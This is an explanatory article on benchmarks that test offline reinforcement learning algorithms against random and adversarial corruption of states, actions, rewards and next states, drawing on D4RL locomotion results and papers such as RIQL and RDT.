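# Random and adversarial data corruption in robustness benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning

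## Offline reinforcement learning and the corrupted-dataset test

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed dataset of past interaction, without collecting more during training. In online reinforcement learning, the program repeatedly tries something, observes the result and adjusts. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this loop is often impractical, because collecting experience is expensive with robots or in healthcare, and letting a half-trained program experiment in traffic is dangerous. However, records of past behaviour often already exist.

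The drawback is that an offline learner depends on those records. An online learner can test a mistaken idea about an action by trying it, but an offline learner has only the dataset, and datasets contain errors. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) mentions errors from noisy sensors, human mislabeling, faults in storage, transmission or memory, and deliberate changes by an attacker. In one of its examples, an annotator providing feedback to train a language model may give a harmful answer a high rating, by accident or deliberately.

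Their paper set the pattern for a family of benchmarks in which researchers corrupt part of a dataset, train an algorithm on the result and measure how well the learned behaviour works. The corruption is either random, meaning noise drawn without regard to its effect on learning, or adversarial, meaning changes chosen to mislead the learner. A year later, *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to smaller datasets and other kinds of robot task.

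### Transitions, returns and critics

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the program observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$, which is a numerical score for the step, and then observes the next state $s'$. For a simulated robot, the state is a list of positions, joint angles and speeds, and the action is the set of torques at the joints. A transition is the record of one step, $(s, a, r, s')$, and a trajectory is a run of consecutive transitions. An offline dataset is a large collection of transitions. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

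The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. During training, algorithms usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Yang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away is weighted at a little over a third of its full value.

A critic, or Q-function, is a learned estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Many algorithms also learn a state value $V(s)$, the expected return from $s$ before the choice of any particular action. One way to train a critic would be to wait for each trajectory to end and add up the rewards. Most of the methods in these benchmarks use a shortcut that Levine and colleagues set out in its textbook form: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A single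 transition is then enough to build a training target,

$$r + \gamma V(s'),$$

and the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it by shrinking the squared difference between the two. The name for this is bootstrapping, because the target contains $V(s')$, itself an estimate that the algorithm is still learning.

Suppose that a transition has a reward of 3, that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that the current estimate of $V(s')$ is 200. The target is 3 + 0.99 × 200 = 201. If $Q(s,a)$ is 190, training pushes it up. If corruption flips the sign of the reward, the target becomes −3 + 198 = 195, which is still close to 201. If corruption instead changes the next state to one with an estimated value of 120, the target drops to 3 + 118.8 = 121.8, and training pushes $Q(s,a)$ down hard, although there was nothing wrong with the action. The error then spreads to earlier transitions, because a lower $Q(s,a)$ lowers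 $V(s)$, which is part of the target for the transition before. Yang and colleagues suspect that errors accumulating along trajectories in this way explain why some algorithms get worse as they train on corrupted data.

Even with clean data, offline learning is difficult because improving on the behaviour in the dataset generally requires an algorithm to judge actions that the dataset does not contain, and the critic's estimates for those actions are unreliable. A policy that chooses actions with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones whose values are overestimated. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) describes two standard remedies, which are to keep the policy close to the recorded actions or to lower the estimated values of unfamiliar ones. Both use the dataset to determine which actions are safe. This is reasonable with good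 data, but it is also why corrupted data might be expected to harm performance.

### D4RL and its locomotion tasks

Nearly all of the early corruption results come from one public collection of offline datasets, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which pairs each dataset with a simulator. Researchers can test a learned policy by running it in the simulator and adding up the reward. To evaluate it in the real world, they must either run it there, which is hard to standardise, or estimate its performance from old logs, which Fu and colleagues judged not yet reliable enough.

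D4RL covers mazes, a robotic hand, a kitchen robot, traffic and driving. The corruption benchmarks have mostly used its three locomotion tasks, which run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper is a single leg that must hop forward, HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged body that must run, and Walker2d is a pair of legs that must walk without falling. Fu and colleagues included these tasks mainly for consistency with earlier work. They also warned that robotic control benchmarks with data from policies trained by reinforcement learning can give a misleading sense of progress.

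Each task comes with several datasets, which differ in the policies that generated them. For the "medium" set, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online with the soft actor-critic algorithm, stopped early and recorded a million transitions from the partially trained policy. The "medium-replay" set contains everything recorded during training up to that medium level, so it includes both poor early attempts and decent later ones. "Medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of expert and weaker data, for two million transitions in all.

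The medium-replay sets are much smaller. In the version that the corruption papers use, Xu and colleagues count 202,000 transitions for HalfCheetah, 302,000 for Walker2d and 402,000 for Hopper. The sets in the original D4RL paper were smaller still, with between about 100,000 and 200,000. HalfCheetah's transitions form 202 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. Hopper's form 2,041 trajectories, averaging under 200 steps, because an episode ends when the body falls. Yang and colleagues chose medium-replay for their main experiments because they thought data gathered during training look more like real data. The mixture of good and bad behaviour is perhaps lifelike, but the physics and the recording are still simulated, and the experimenters introduced every error in the dataset.

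Raw returns differ a good deal from task to task, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A score of 0 matches the average return of a policy that acts uniformly at random, and 100 matches an expert, which for the locomotion tasks is a fully trained soft actor-critic policy. On HalfCheetah, the random policy's return is about −280 and the expert's is 12,135. Fu and colleagues trained a policy by plain imitation of the medium dataset, and its return of 4,196 gives a score of 100 × (4,196 + 280) / (12,135 + 280), or about 36. Scores can exceed 100, as when the same method reached 111.9 on Hopper's medium-expert dataset, and a policy that does worse than the random policy scores below 0.

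D4RL remains in use. *Minari* (2026), which describes a library of reinforcement learning datasets, lists 31 from D4RL, and *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports results on the three locomotion tasks.

### The algorithms that recur

Ten algorithms appear repeatedly in the corruption results. The simplest is behaviour cloning (BC), which learns to predict the recorded action from the state and ignores rewards.

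Four of the others learn pessimistic value estimates. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trains a critic whose estimates are meant to stay below the true value of the policy. EDAC and MSG each train several critics and lower an action's value when the critics' estimates of it differ. UWMSG adds a weighting to MSG that reduces the influence of transitions for which the critics' estimates are uncertain. It comes from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), which appeared at about the same time as Yang and colleagues' paper and included its own tests of random and adversarial corruption of rewards and next states.

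Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values from recorded actions only, then imitates the dataset's actions, giving more weight to those that look better than average for their state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes from IQL that a policy can improve without a search for the best action outside the data. SQL also learns values and then imitates selectively. Yang and colleagues proposed Robust IQL (RIQL), which modifies IQL by rescaling the observations, using a training loss that is less sensitive to extreme targets, and taking a cautious estimate from several critics.

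The Decision Transformer (DT) is a sequence model with no critic. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from recent states and actions and the reward still to come in the trajectory. Xu and colleagues built the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) from it. RDT gives less weight to actions and rewards that it predicts badly, and partway through training it starts replacing the most suspicious ones with its own predictions.

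### The test, step by step

The procedure of Yang and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Take a clean dataset, usually one of the medium-replay sets.
2. Choose a target component (state, action, reward or next state) and alter it in a fixed fraction of the transitions, the corruption rate, with a limit on the size of each alteration, the corruption scale. For random corruption the alteration is noise. For adversarial corruption of states, actions and next states, repeated gradient steps find a change that lowers the estimate of a critic trained beforehand on clean data; adversarial reward corruption simply flips the sign.
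3. Train the algorithm on the altered dataset. Nothing in the data marks which transitions are false.
4. Run the finished policy in the uncorrupted simulator and compute its normalised score.

In their main experiments they altered 30 per cent of the transitions, or about 120,000 for Hopper. They trained each algorithm for three million gradient steps, ran the trained policy for ten trajectories of at most 1,000 steps, and averaged the results over four random seeds.

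The simulator in the last step is clean, so any drop in score relative to training on clean data reflects what the algorithm learned, not faulty joints or cameras during evaluation. A separate test perturbs observations at deployment, so the policy receives false readings while it acts. Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment that combined the two tests.

Yang and colleagues report both an algorithm's average score after corruption and the percentage by which it falls short of the same algorithm's score on clean data. Under random corruption, BC and EDAC had almost the same average score across the three tasks and four target components (23.7 and 23.5), but BC had lost 0.4 per cent of its clean performance and EDAC 68.5 per cent. BC's loss was small partly because its clean score was already low, since it copies everything in a mixed-quality dataset, including the poor attempts. Someone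 who has to deploy a policy will care mostly about the score, while the percentage is more useful for finding out how corruption affects a method.

Later work has kept most of this test. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested IQL and RIQL on D4RL under random and adversarial corruption, and changed only the optimiser. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) keeps the 30 per cent corruption rate and the scale of 1 for the offline phase, then continues training the policy online on data with a corruption rate of 50 per cent. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) departs further from the test. It replaces between 20 and 40 per cent of the collected actions with uniformly random ones, and uses a cube-manipulation task and a maze task from OGBench, a newer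 collection, instead of the D4RL locomotion tasks.

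## Which part of the data is corrupted

The four parts of a transition do different jobs in training, so the effect of an error depends on where it falls. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is convenient for tracing this, because it uses all four and trains with three separate losses. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, with a minus sign added to the last so that training minimises all three, they are

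$$L_Q = \big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

$$L_V = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big| \,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2$$

$$L_\pi = -\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The first loss trains the critic, and the second trains the state value V(s). With τ set to 0.7, the second loss penalises a value that is too low more than one that is too high, so V(s) settles above the average for the recorded actions. The third loss trains the policy to imitate the recorded action, with a weight that grows exponentially with the difference between the critic's value for that action and V(s). With β at 3, as in these experiments, raising that difference by 1 multiplies the weight by about 20.

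### How each error reaches the policy

The state is an input to all three losses. If it is corrupted, the critic and the state-value function learn returns for the wrong state, and the policy learns to respond to one state with an action chosen in another. The states in the clean simulator used for evaluation are also distributed differently from those in training. When Yang and colleagues varied the corruption rate, state corruption was the hardest kind for their own algorithm, Robust IQL (RIQL), which they attribute to this shift in distribution.

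The action is both an input to the critic and the label that the policy imitates. A corrupted action therefore directly trains the policy to imitate the wrong action, and it trains the critic to attribute the outcome to an action the robot did not take.

IQL uses the reward only in the critic's target, and a corrupted reward can affect the policy only by changing the imitation weights. The next state also appears only in that target, as the input to V. IQL trains V on the states in the dataset, which include nearly every next state when the data is clean. A corrupted next state may resemble none of these states, and V(s') can then be badly wrong because it is an extrapolation.

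Yang and colleagues examined 2,048 training targets after IQL had finished training. Reward corruption hardly changed their distribution, whereas next-state corruption gave it heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were far more common than in a normal distribution. A squared loss gives such values great influence. IQL's implementation also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Under next-state corruption, this pushed the estimates down repeatedly until they diverged. A version with a single critic did better under next-state corruption but worse under most other kinds.

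RIQL's remedies fit this account. When Yang and colleagues removed RIQL's parts one at a time, they found that the Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme targets, helped more against corrupted rewards and next states, while the cautious estimate from several critics helped more against corrupted states and actions.

The theory in the same paper also separates the two groups. For record i, let ζᵢ bound the shift in the value target that false rewards and next states cause. Let ζ′ᵢ bound the ratio between an action's probability in the corrupted data and in the clean data, which captures false states and actions. The total corruption is

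$$\zeta = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(2\zeta_i + \log \zeta'_i\big),$$

and the part of the lost return that comes from corruption is at most proportional to the square root of ζ/N. The logarithm means that the bound tolerates large errors in states and actions better than large errors in targets. However, the proof assumes that training has already recovered the optimal value function, which is doubtful when the targets have heavy tails. Yang and colleagues offer a separate argument, based on the Huber loss, that it can still be recovered.

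The harm from a bad critic also depends on how the policy uses it. In IQL, the critic can only reweight actions already in the dataset. Yang and colleagues tried a variant that kept IQL's value learning but trained the policy to choose whatever action the critic rated highest. With 10 per cent corruption of every component, the variant's score fell almost to zero, well below behaviour cloning (BC).

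The table compares IQL with BC and with the Decision Transformer (DT).

| Component | BC | IQL | DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Policy input | Input to policy, critic and state value | Input at its own step and later ones |
| Action | Imitation label | Imitation label and critic input | Label, then input at later steps |
| Reward | Unused | Part of the value target | Summed into the reward still to come |
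| Next state | Unused | Bootstrapped value in the target | Not stored separately |

DT is unusual in taking the return-to-go, the total reward still to come, as an input at each step, so one false reward also changes this input at every earlier step. These errors can be fairly harmless. If 30 per cent of the rewards flip sign, a return-to-go summed over many steps shrinks to roughly 40 per cent of its true size (0.7 − 0.3), but it shrinks by about the same proportion in good and bad trajectories, so the better ones mostly keep the higher numbers.

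Changing an algorithm's design can give corrupted data a new way to affect training. The Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) predicts rewards as well as actions, so rewards become training targets. Xu and colleagues found that adding reward prediction to the Decision Transformer improved its scores under random state and action corruption, but that the modified model did poorly when the rewards were corrupted. RDT needs its other safeguards to make up for this weakness.

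### Why behaviour cloning has constant scores

BC minimises −log π(a | s), which contains neither the reward nor the next state, so corrupting those two components does not change the data it trains on. In Yang and colleagues' results, BC scores 35.8 on HalfCheetah, 16.0 on Walker2d and 19.5 on Hopper under both reward and next-state corruption, whether the corruption is random or adversarial. In Xu and colleagues' results, BC averages 38.9 across nine tasks whether the rewards are corrupted randomly or adversarially.

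Six of BC's twelve scores in each of Yang and colleagues' main comparisons are therefore clean-data scores. BC's clean average over the three tasks is 23.8. Random state corruption lowered it to 21.5, a loss of nearly 10 per cent, while the average under random action corruption was slightly higher, at 25.7. Averaging these with the six scores that could not change gives 23.7, which is the reported 0.4 per cent loss under random corruption. In the adversarial comparison, action corruption halved BC's score, but the same averaging gives an overall loss of 13.4 per cent.

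Behavior cloning (BC) is robust to false rewards because it doesn't use rewards. This is an advantage when the rewards are bad, but it is not evidence that BC copes well with errors in the states and actions it does use.

### One state, two copies

In a dataset of separate transitions, almost every state appears twice, as the next state of one transition and as the state of the one after it. Yang and colleagues corrupt these copies independently, so corrupting the next state in one transition does not change the state in the following one.

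In an appendix, Yang and colleagues give three reasons for treating the components separately. Doing so shows how vulnerable an algorithm is to errors in each. It also matches theoretical work on offline learning that allows arbitrary changes to the four-part record. Finally, methods that learn from bootstrapped targets commonly load four-part records into memory, where a fault or an intruder could change one copy of a state but not the other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consider datasets that lack separately stored next states.

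Independent corruption also leaves redundant information in the dataset. If only the states are corrupted, each correct value is still stored as the next state of the previous transition. A program that compared neighbouring transitions could restore nearly every corrupted state, apart from the first in each trajectory. The critic-based algorithms in the benchmark don't make this comparison, because they train on transitions drawn individually from the dataset.

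Xu and colleagues instead store each trajectory as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and split it into transitions only for the algorithms that need them. Each state is stored only once, so a corrupted state appears both as the next state of one transition and as the state of the following one, with no clean copy to compare it with. This leaves only three components to corrupt, since corrupting a next state is the same as corrupting a state.

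The data format therefore changes how many transitions a given corruption rate affects. Altering 30 per cent of the states in Yang and colleagues' format affects 30 per cent of the transitions. In the trajectory format, a transition is unaffected only if both of its states are unaltered, so the same rate affects 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, of the transitions.

The difference also affects how to read the DT results in Yang and colleagues' paper. As they point out, state and next-state corruption are identical for DT because it takes trajectories as input. Under random corruption, both give scores of 33.7 on HalfCheetah, 54.5 on Walker2d and 65.2 on Hopper. The reported average of 46.0 over twelve settings counts these three results twice. Counting them once lowers the average to 44.2 over nine settings. For adversarial corruption, the same correction lowers the average from 42.7 to 40.1. These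 small drops occur because DT performs much better with false states than with false actions.

There is only weak evidence that the storage format affects how well an algorithm does. The closest thing to a test is Xu and colleagues' run of RIQL on the full locomotion datasets. RIQL averaged 22.7 under random state corruption, about 17 points below the 39.4 in Yang and colleagues' paper. Its averages were also about 15 points lower under action corruption and 10 points lower under reward corruption, which both work the same way in the two formats. The larger drop for states would fit with trajectory storage making the task harder. But Xu and colleagues also trained RIQL for only a third as long and suggest that it had not converged, so the shorter training could have contributed to the drop.

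Later papers use different formats. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, keep the four-part record. Their method treats the record's elements as evidence about the value of the action, and gives less weight to records for which that value is especially uncertain. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* also alters individual transitions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, store the data as trajectories and propose using a diffusion model, a type of generative network that learns to remove noise, to repair false entries before training.

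Liu and colleagues also tested deleting the corrupted samples. Even when they knew exactly which states were false, deletion did not fully restore the algorithms' clean scores, particularly with a tenth of the data. The sequence models stopped working because they need unbroken trajectories. In the trajectory format, each deleted state can spoil two transitions, so removing 30 per cent of the states would leave about half of the transitions intact.

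### Corrupting several components at once

For mixed corruption, Yang and colleagues repeat the random draw for each component. They choose a fraction c of the transitions and alter the states, choose again and alter the actions, and do the same for rewards and next states. A transition stays clean only if all four draws miss it. At a rate of 0.3 the expected clean share is

$$(1 - 0.3)^4 = 0.7^4 \approx 0.24.$$

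When each of a transition's four parts is corrupted independently at a rate of 30 per cent, about 76 per cent of transitions contain some error, and fewer than 1 per cent are corrupted in all four parts. Yang and colleagues ran their own mixed experiments at lower rates of 10 and 20 per cent, which leave 66 and 41 per cent of transitions clean.

Xu and colleagues corrupt states, actions and rewards at 30 per cent each. If the three draws are independent, 0.7³, or 34 per cent, of time steps are clean. A critic-based algorithm also needs the next state to be correct, which lowers the share of clean transitions to 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. At the same corruption rate, the format with three components therefore gives such an algorithm the same share of clean transitions as the format with four.

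Similar terms have different meanings in other papers. Liu and colleagues' "full-element" corruption adds noise to whole triplets of state, action and reward. If a single draw selects each triplet, 70 per cent of time steps stay clean, about twice as many as with separate draws for the three elements. The random "mixed attack" in *Robust Policy Expansion* corrupts only next states, randomly in the offline data and adversarially in the data collected later online.

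Corrupting every element of the data sometimes does little more damage than corrupting states alone. In Liu and colleagues' random-corruption tests, RDT averaged 51.9 with only states corrupted and 51.8 with full-element corruption, while RIQL fell from 24.7 to 22.9. DT fell further, from 45.0 to 32.7. State corruption therefore accounts for most of the harm to the two robust algorithms, RDT and RIQL, in this setting. Xu and Chen also identify state corruption and mixed corruption as the cases where even robust algorithms fail.

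### False records and noisy collection

"Random actions" can mean two different things. Suppose Hopper pushes off with a strong torque, moves forward and earns a high reward. If someone later changes the recorded torque to a weak one, the record falsely pairs the weak torque with the result of the strong one, and the critic learns that a weak push works well.

Now suppose the robot really does apply a weak torque, chosen at random during collection, and stumbles. The recorded reward and next state are the true results of that action, so the critic correctly learns that a weak torque works badly. The example may even help the critic by showing it an action that the usual policy would have avoided. BC imitates the weak torque whether or not the robot actually applied it.

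*Drift Q-Learning* tests the second case. The paper calls its data corrupted, but the random actions are taken during collection, so in the terms used by Yang and colleagues the data are accurate records of worse behaviour. Each random action also changes the states the robot visits afterwards. A good score shows that an algorithm can learn from erratic behaviour, but not that it can cope with inaccurate records.

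The same distinction applies to states. If a sensor is noisy during data collection, the policy reacts to the noisy reading. The recorded action is then a sensible response to the recorded state, even though the true state was different. The benchmarks add noise after collection, so the recorded action responds to a state that the dataset no longer contains.

### Which real faults look like this

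Corrupted states are most like readings from a faulty sensor. Trajectory storage models this better, since a robot normally takes one reading per time step and the log uses it as both the next state of one transition and the current state of the following one. But a real sensor may drift or stick for many steps in a row, whereas the benchmarks pick states at random from across the dataset. Random selection probably favours sequence models. Yang and colleagues attribute DT's strength under state corruption to its use of earlier steps, which would help less if those steps were wrong too.

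Recorded actions could be wrong because a log stores the commanded torque when the motor delivered a different one, or because a person labelling demonstrations made mistakes. The closest case for rewards is human feedback, where a high rating for a harmful answer is much like flipping the sign of a reward, although annotators' mistakes are likely to cluster around difficult or ambiguous questions.

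Next-state corruption is the hardest kind to match with an everyday fault. In Yang and colleagues' version, the corruption alters the next state in one record, but the following record still starts from the original, correct state. Damage to a stored or loaded copy would produce that pattern, as would an attacker who edits individual fields. The papers often call this "dynamics" corruption, but it differs from a change in the physics, such as a slippery floor, because a robot that slips starts its next record from wherever it ended up.

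## How often and how strongly the data are corrupted

The corruption rate $c$ sets how often the chosen component is corrupted, and the corruption scale $\epsilon$ sets how strongly. Yang and colleagues used $c = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 1$ for their main results, and later papers have often used the same values. However, a scale of 1 means something quite different for a state than for a reward.

### The formulas for random corruption

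From a dataset of $N$ transitions, the procedure picks $cN$ at random. To corrupt a state with $d$ features, it adds separate noise to each one:

$$\hat{s} = s + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{std}(s), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Uniform}[-\epsilon, \epsilon]^{d}$$

Here std(s) contains the standard deviation of each feature over the whole dataset, and λ is a newly drawn list of random numbers, one per feature. Actions and next states follow the same formula with their own standard deviations. The maximum noise is therefore proportional to each feature's standard deviation. At a scale of 1, a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians changes by at most 0.1 radians, and a speed with a standard deviation of 3 metres per second changes by at most 3 metres per second.

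This noise is moderate for any one feature, with an average shift of half a standard deviation and a correlation of about 0.87 between the altered and true values. But the shifts add up across features. A Walker2d or HalfCheetah state has 17 features, so an altered state typically lies about √(17/3), or 2.4, standard deviations from the true one in straight-line distance. Because the noise changes angles and speeds independently, it can also produce combinations that the simulated body would never reach. The formulas include no clipping, so noise can push a recorded torque past the joint's maximum.

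For rewards, the procedure discards the true value and draws a new one:

$$\hat{r} \sim \text{Uniform}[-30\epsilon, 30\epsilon]$$

The false rewards completely replace the originals, and their range is the same for every task, regardless of the size of the task's own rewards. The HalfCheetah expert's return of 12,135 over 1,000 steps averages about 12 per step. At a scale of 1, roughly 60 per cent of the false rewards are larger than that in absolute value.

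### Why reward noise has a factor of 30

Yang and colleagues chose the factor because they had noticed that offline algorithms tended to withstand small random errors in the rewards but failed when the errors were large. For the resistance to small errors, they cite *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023), which reports a more drastic test.

Li and colleagues made three versions of each dataset, replacing every reward with zero in the first, a random number between 0 and 1 in the second, and the negative of the true reward in the third. They trained five algorithms, including IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer, on D4RL and on the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, producing about 16,000 policies. Many of these policies performed well. On Hopper, an algorithm called ATAC often learned from wrong rewards to hop significantly better than the policy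 that had collected the data, and in some cases better than ATAC trained on the true rewards.

Their explanation has two parts. One is the pessimism of offline algorithms about unfamiliar actions. Even with a useless reward, a pessimistic algorithm prefers policies that can stay among the recorded states for a long time, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. The other part is a bias in the data. A fall ends a Hopper episode, so the long trajectories in the dataset are mostly the good ones, and a policy that stays within the data has to avoid falling. Formally, the algorithm approximately solves

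$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\tilde{r}} \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the data},$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the wrong reward. If every policy that meets the constraint is a good one, the reward hardly matters.

On this account, the effect should also disappear in HalfCheetah, where every trajectory has 1,000 steps and length therefore does not indicate quality. Policies trained on wrong rewards there mostly did no better than behaviour cloning (BC). The effect should disappear too in the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, which contain varied behaviour and many ways to stay within the data, and wrong rewards generally gave worse policies there than true ones. Yang and colleagues used these medium-replay datasets for their main experiments, so the survival instinct is probably not the main reason small reward errors did little harm in them.

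Two simpler reasons seem more important. The first is that the reward is a small part of the critic's target. In the earlier example, a reward of 3 plus a discounted next-state value of 198 gave a target of 201. Replacing the reward with a number between −1 and 1 gives a target between 197 and 199, at most 2 per cent off. If the replacement can be between −30 and 30, the target can be anywhere from 168 to 228.

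The second reason is that random errors average out. If 70 per cent of rewards are true and the rest average zero, the expected reward for any action is 0.7 times the true one, and multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. The errors still add scatter, which a critic can remove by averaging over enough similar transitions. At ±30 the scatter has a standard deviation of nearly 10 per reward, several times a typical reward on these tasks, so the critic needs much more data.

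The algorithms' scores did differ under the heavier corruption. The averages below cover the three locomotion tasks and come from Yang and colleagues' results for random reward corruption.

| Algorithm | Average score |
|---|---|
| IQL | 59.1 |
| CQL | 57.6 |
| SQL | 42.6 |
| MSG | 20.3 |
| EDAC | 15.2 |

IQL and CQL held up reasonably well even at ±30. The two that failed, MSG and EDAC, both rely on disagreement between several critics.

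Raising the corruption scale until some algorithms fail is a sensible way to compare algorithms, since a test that all of them pass cannot rank them. But it makes comparisons between components of the data hard to interpret. Reward corruption would have looked almost harmless if the rewards had stayed within ±1, and it might have looked like the worst kind at ±300. Yang and colleagues also reduced the state scale to 0.3 on the AntMaze navigation tasks because the algorithms were more sensitive there.

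Large errors are also easier to detect and less realistic than small ones. Discarding HalfCheetah rewards above 15 or below −15 would remove half of the false rewards without any learning. Small errors that look plausible are probably closer to what a careless human rater would produce, but the benchmark moved to larger errors because the small ones did too little damage.

Li and colleagues suggest a control that would help here, which is to train each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones. From the worst of the three wrong-reward results they calculate an index of how far the data alone can carry an algorithm:

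$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^{*}}{\max\{J^{*} - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\, 0\}}$$

Each $J$ is a return measured with the true reward, and $J^{*}$ is an estimate of the best possible return. If the best return is 100, the index is 5 when the worst of the three returns is 80, and 1 when the worst is 0. For ATAC, the index was infinite on the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, because even the worst wrong reward gave a policy as good as the estimated best. Yang and colleagues compare against BC, which ignores rewards but has no survival instinct. When an algorithm beats BC under reward corruption, some of its lead may therefore come from pessimism and the data rather than from an ability to use damaged rewards.

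### Default settings and task-specific settings

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* sets the corruption rate and scale separately for each task in its experiments with UWMSG, because tasks vary in how well they resist corruption. The table compares these settings with those for RIQL and for RPEX, the algorithm proposed in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*. Each cell gives the rate followed by the scale or, where the corruption replaces rewards with newly drawn ones, the range of the new rewards.

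| Test | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWMSG, random rewards | 20%, ±30 | 30%, ±30 | 20%, ±30 |
| UWMSG, random next states | 20%, 2.0 | 10%, 0.5 | 10%, 0.5 |
| UWMSG, adversarial rewards | 20%, 3.0 | 20%, 3.0 | 10%, 5.0 |
| UWMSG, adversarial next states | 30%, 1.2 | 10%, 0.3 | 10%, 0.5 |
| RIQL, random rewards | 30%, ±30 | 30%, ±30 | 30%, ±30 |
| RIQL, all other main tests | 30%, 1.0 | 30%, 1.0 | 30%, 1.0 |
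| RPEX, random rewards, offline | 30%, ±30 | 30%, ±30 | 30%, ±30 |
| RPEX, random rewards, online | 50%, ±30 | 50%, ±30 | 50%, ±30 |
| RPEX, other random tests, offline | 30%, 1.0 | 30%, 1.0 | 30%, 1.0 |
| RPEX, other random tests, online | 50%, 1.0 | 50%, 1.0 | 50%, 1.0 |

The UWMSG experiments draw random rewards from Uniform[−ε, ε] with ε = 30. The RIQL formula gives the same range with ε = 1, so the two ε values can't be compared directly.

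Setting the corruption rate and scale separately for each task avoids experiments in which every algorithm scores near zero, but it rules out comparisons between tasks. HalfCheetah's random next-state corruption has twice the rate and four times the scale of Walker2d's. HalfCheetah also uses the medium dataset, with about a million transitions, while the other two tasks use medium-replay.

The two papers use the same datasets for Walker2d and Hopper, so their results show how a single algorithm performs at different levels of corruption. With 10 per cent of next states corrupted at a scale of 0.5, UWMSG's returns correspond to normalised scores of about 50 on Walker2d and 66 on Hopper. With 30 per cent corrupted at a scale of 1, Yang and colleagues report scores of 6.5 and 18.7.

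Some of that difference could come from how each team ran the algorithm. Both papers tested random rewards on Walker2d at 30 per cent and ±30, which allows a rough check. UWMSG scored about 48 in one and 65.9 in the other, with standard deviations of 13 to 14 points across repeated runs. MSG scored about 12 and 18.4. These gaps are much smaller than the fall under next-state corruption, so most of that fall is probably due to the difference in the amount of corruption. Read separately, the papers would lead to opposite conclusions about whether UWMSG copes with corrupted next states, with only the first suggesting that it does.

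RPEX uses the RIQL formulas for its offline phase, including the factor of 30, and adds a higher corruption rate for online training. The stated reason for using two rates is to reflect real conditions better, but no measured error rate supports either number. The main text applies the 50 per cent online probability to trajectories, while the appendix applies it to transitions. Half of each online training batch comes from the offline data, so about 40 per cent of its records are corrupted on average.

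Even with this higher rate, online training often helped. In *Robust Policy Expansion*, the average score over twelve settings rose from 44.5 to 50.3 when IQL continued training online, and from 58.4 to 75.2 for RPEX, which starts from a policy trained with RIQL. The effect depended heavily on which component was corrupted. Plain IQL rose from 64.7 to 106.8 on Walker2d with corrupted actions, but fell from 75.8 to 36.1 on Hopper with corrupted states. The robot acts in a clean simulator and the program corrupts the new data only when storing them, so online training still adds fresh, partly correct experience.

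### Cumulative corruption

The theory in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* combines rate and scale into one number, the cumulative corruption ζ, which adds up how far the corruption shifts the critic's target in each transition. The shift in one transition is at most the change in the reward plus the total variation distance between the true and corrupted distributions of the next state. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1.

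An experimenter cannot easily measure that distance in a simulator. By assuming that both distributions are normal with the same fixed variance, the paper bounds it by an expression that grows with the distance between their means, and then approximates the total as

$$\zeta = |D| \times c \times \epsilon,$$

where |D| is the number of transitions in the dataset. For Walker2d's medium-replay set, with 30 per cent of the rewards corrupted at a scale of 30,

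$$\zeta = 302{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 30 \approx 2.72 \text{ million}.$$

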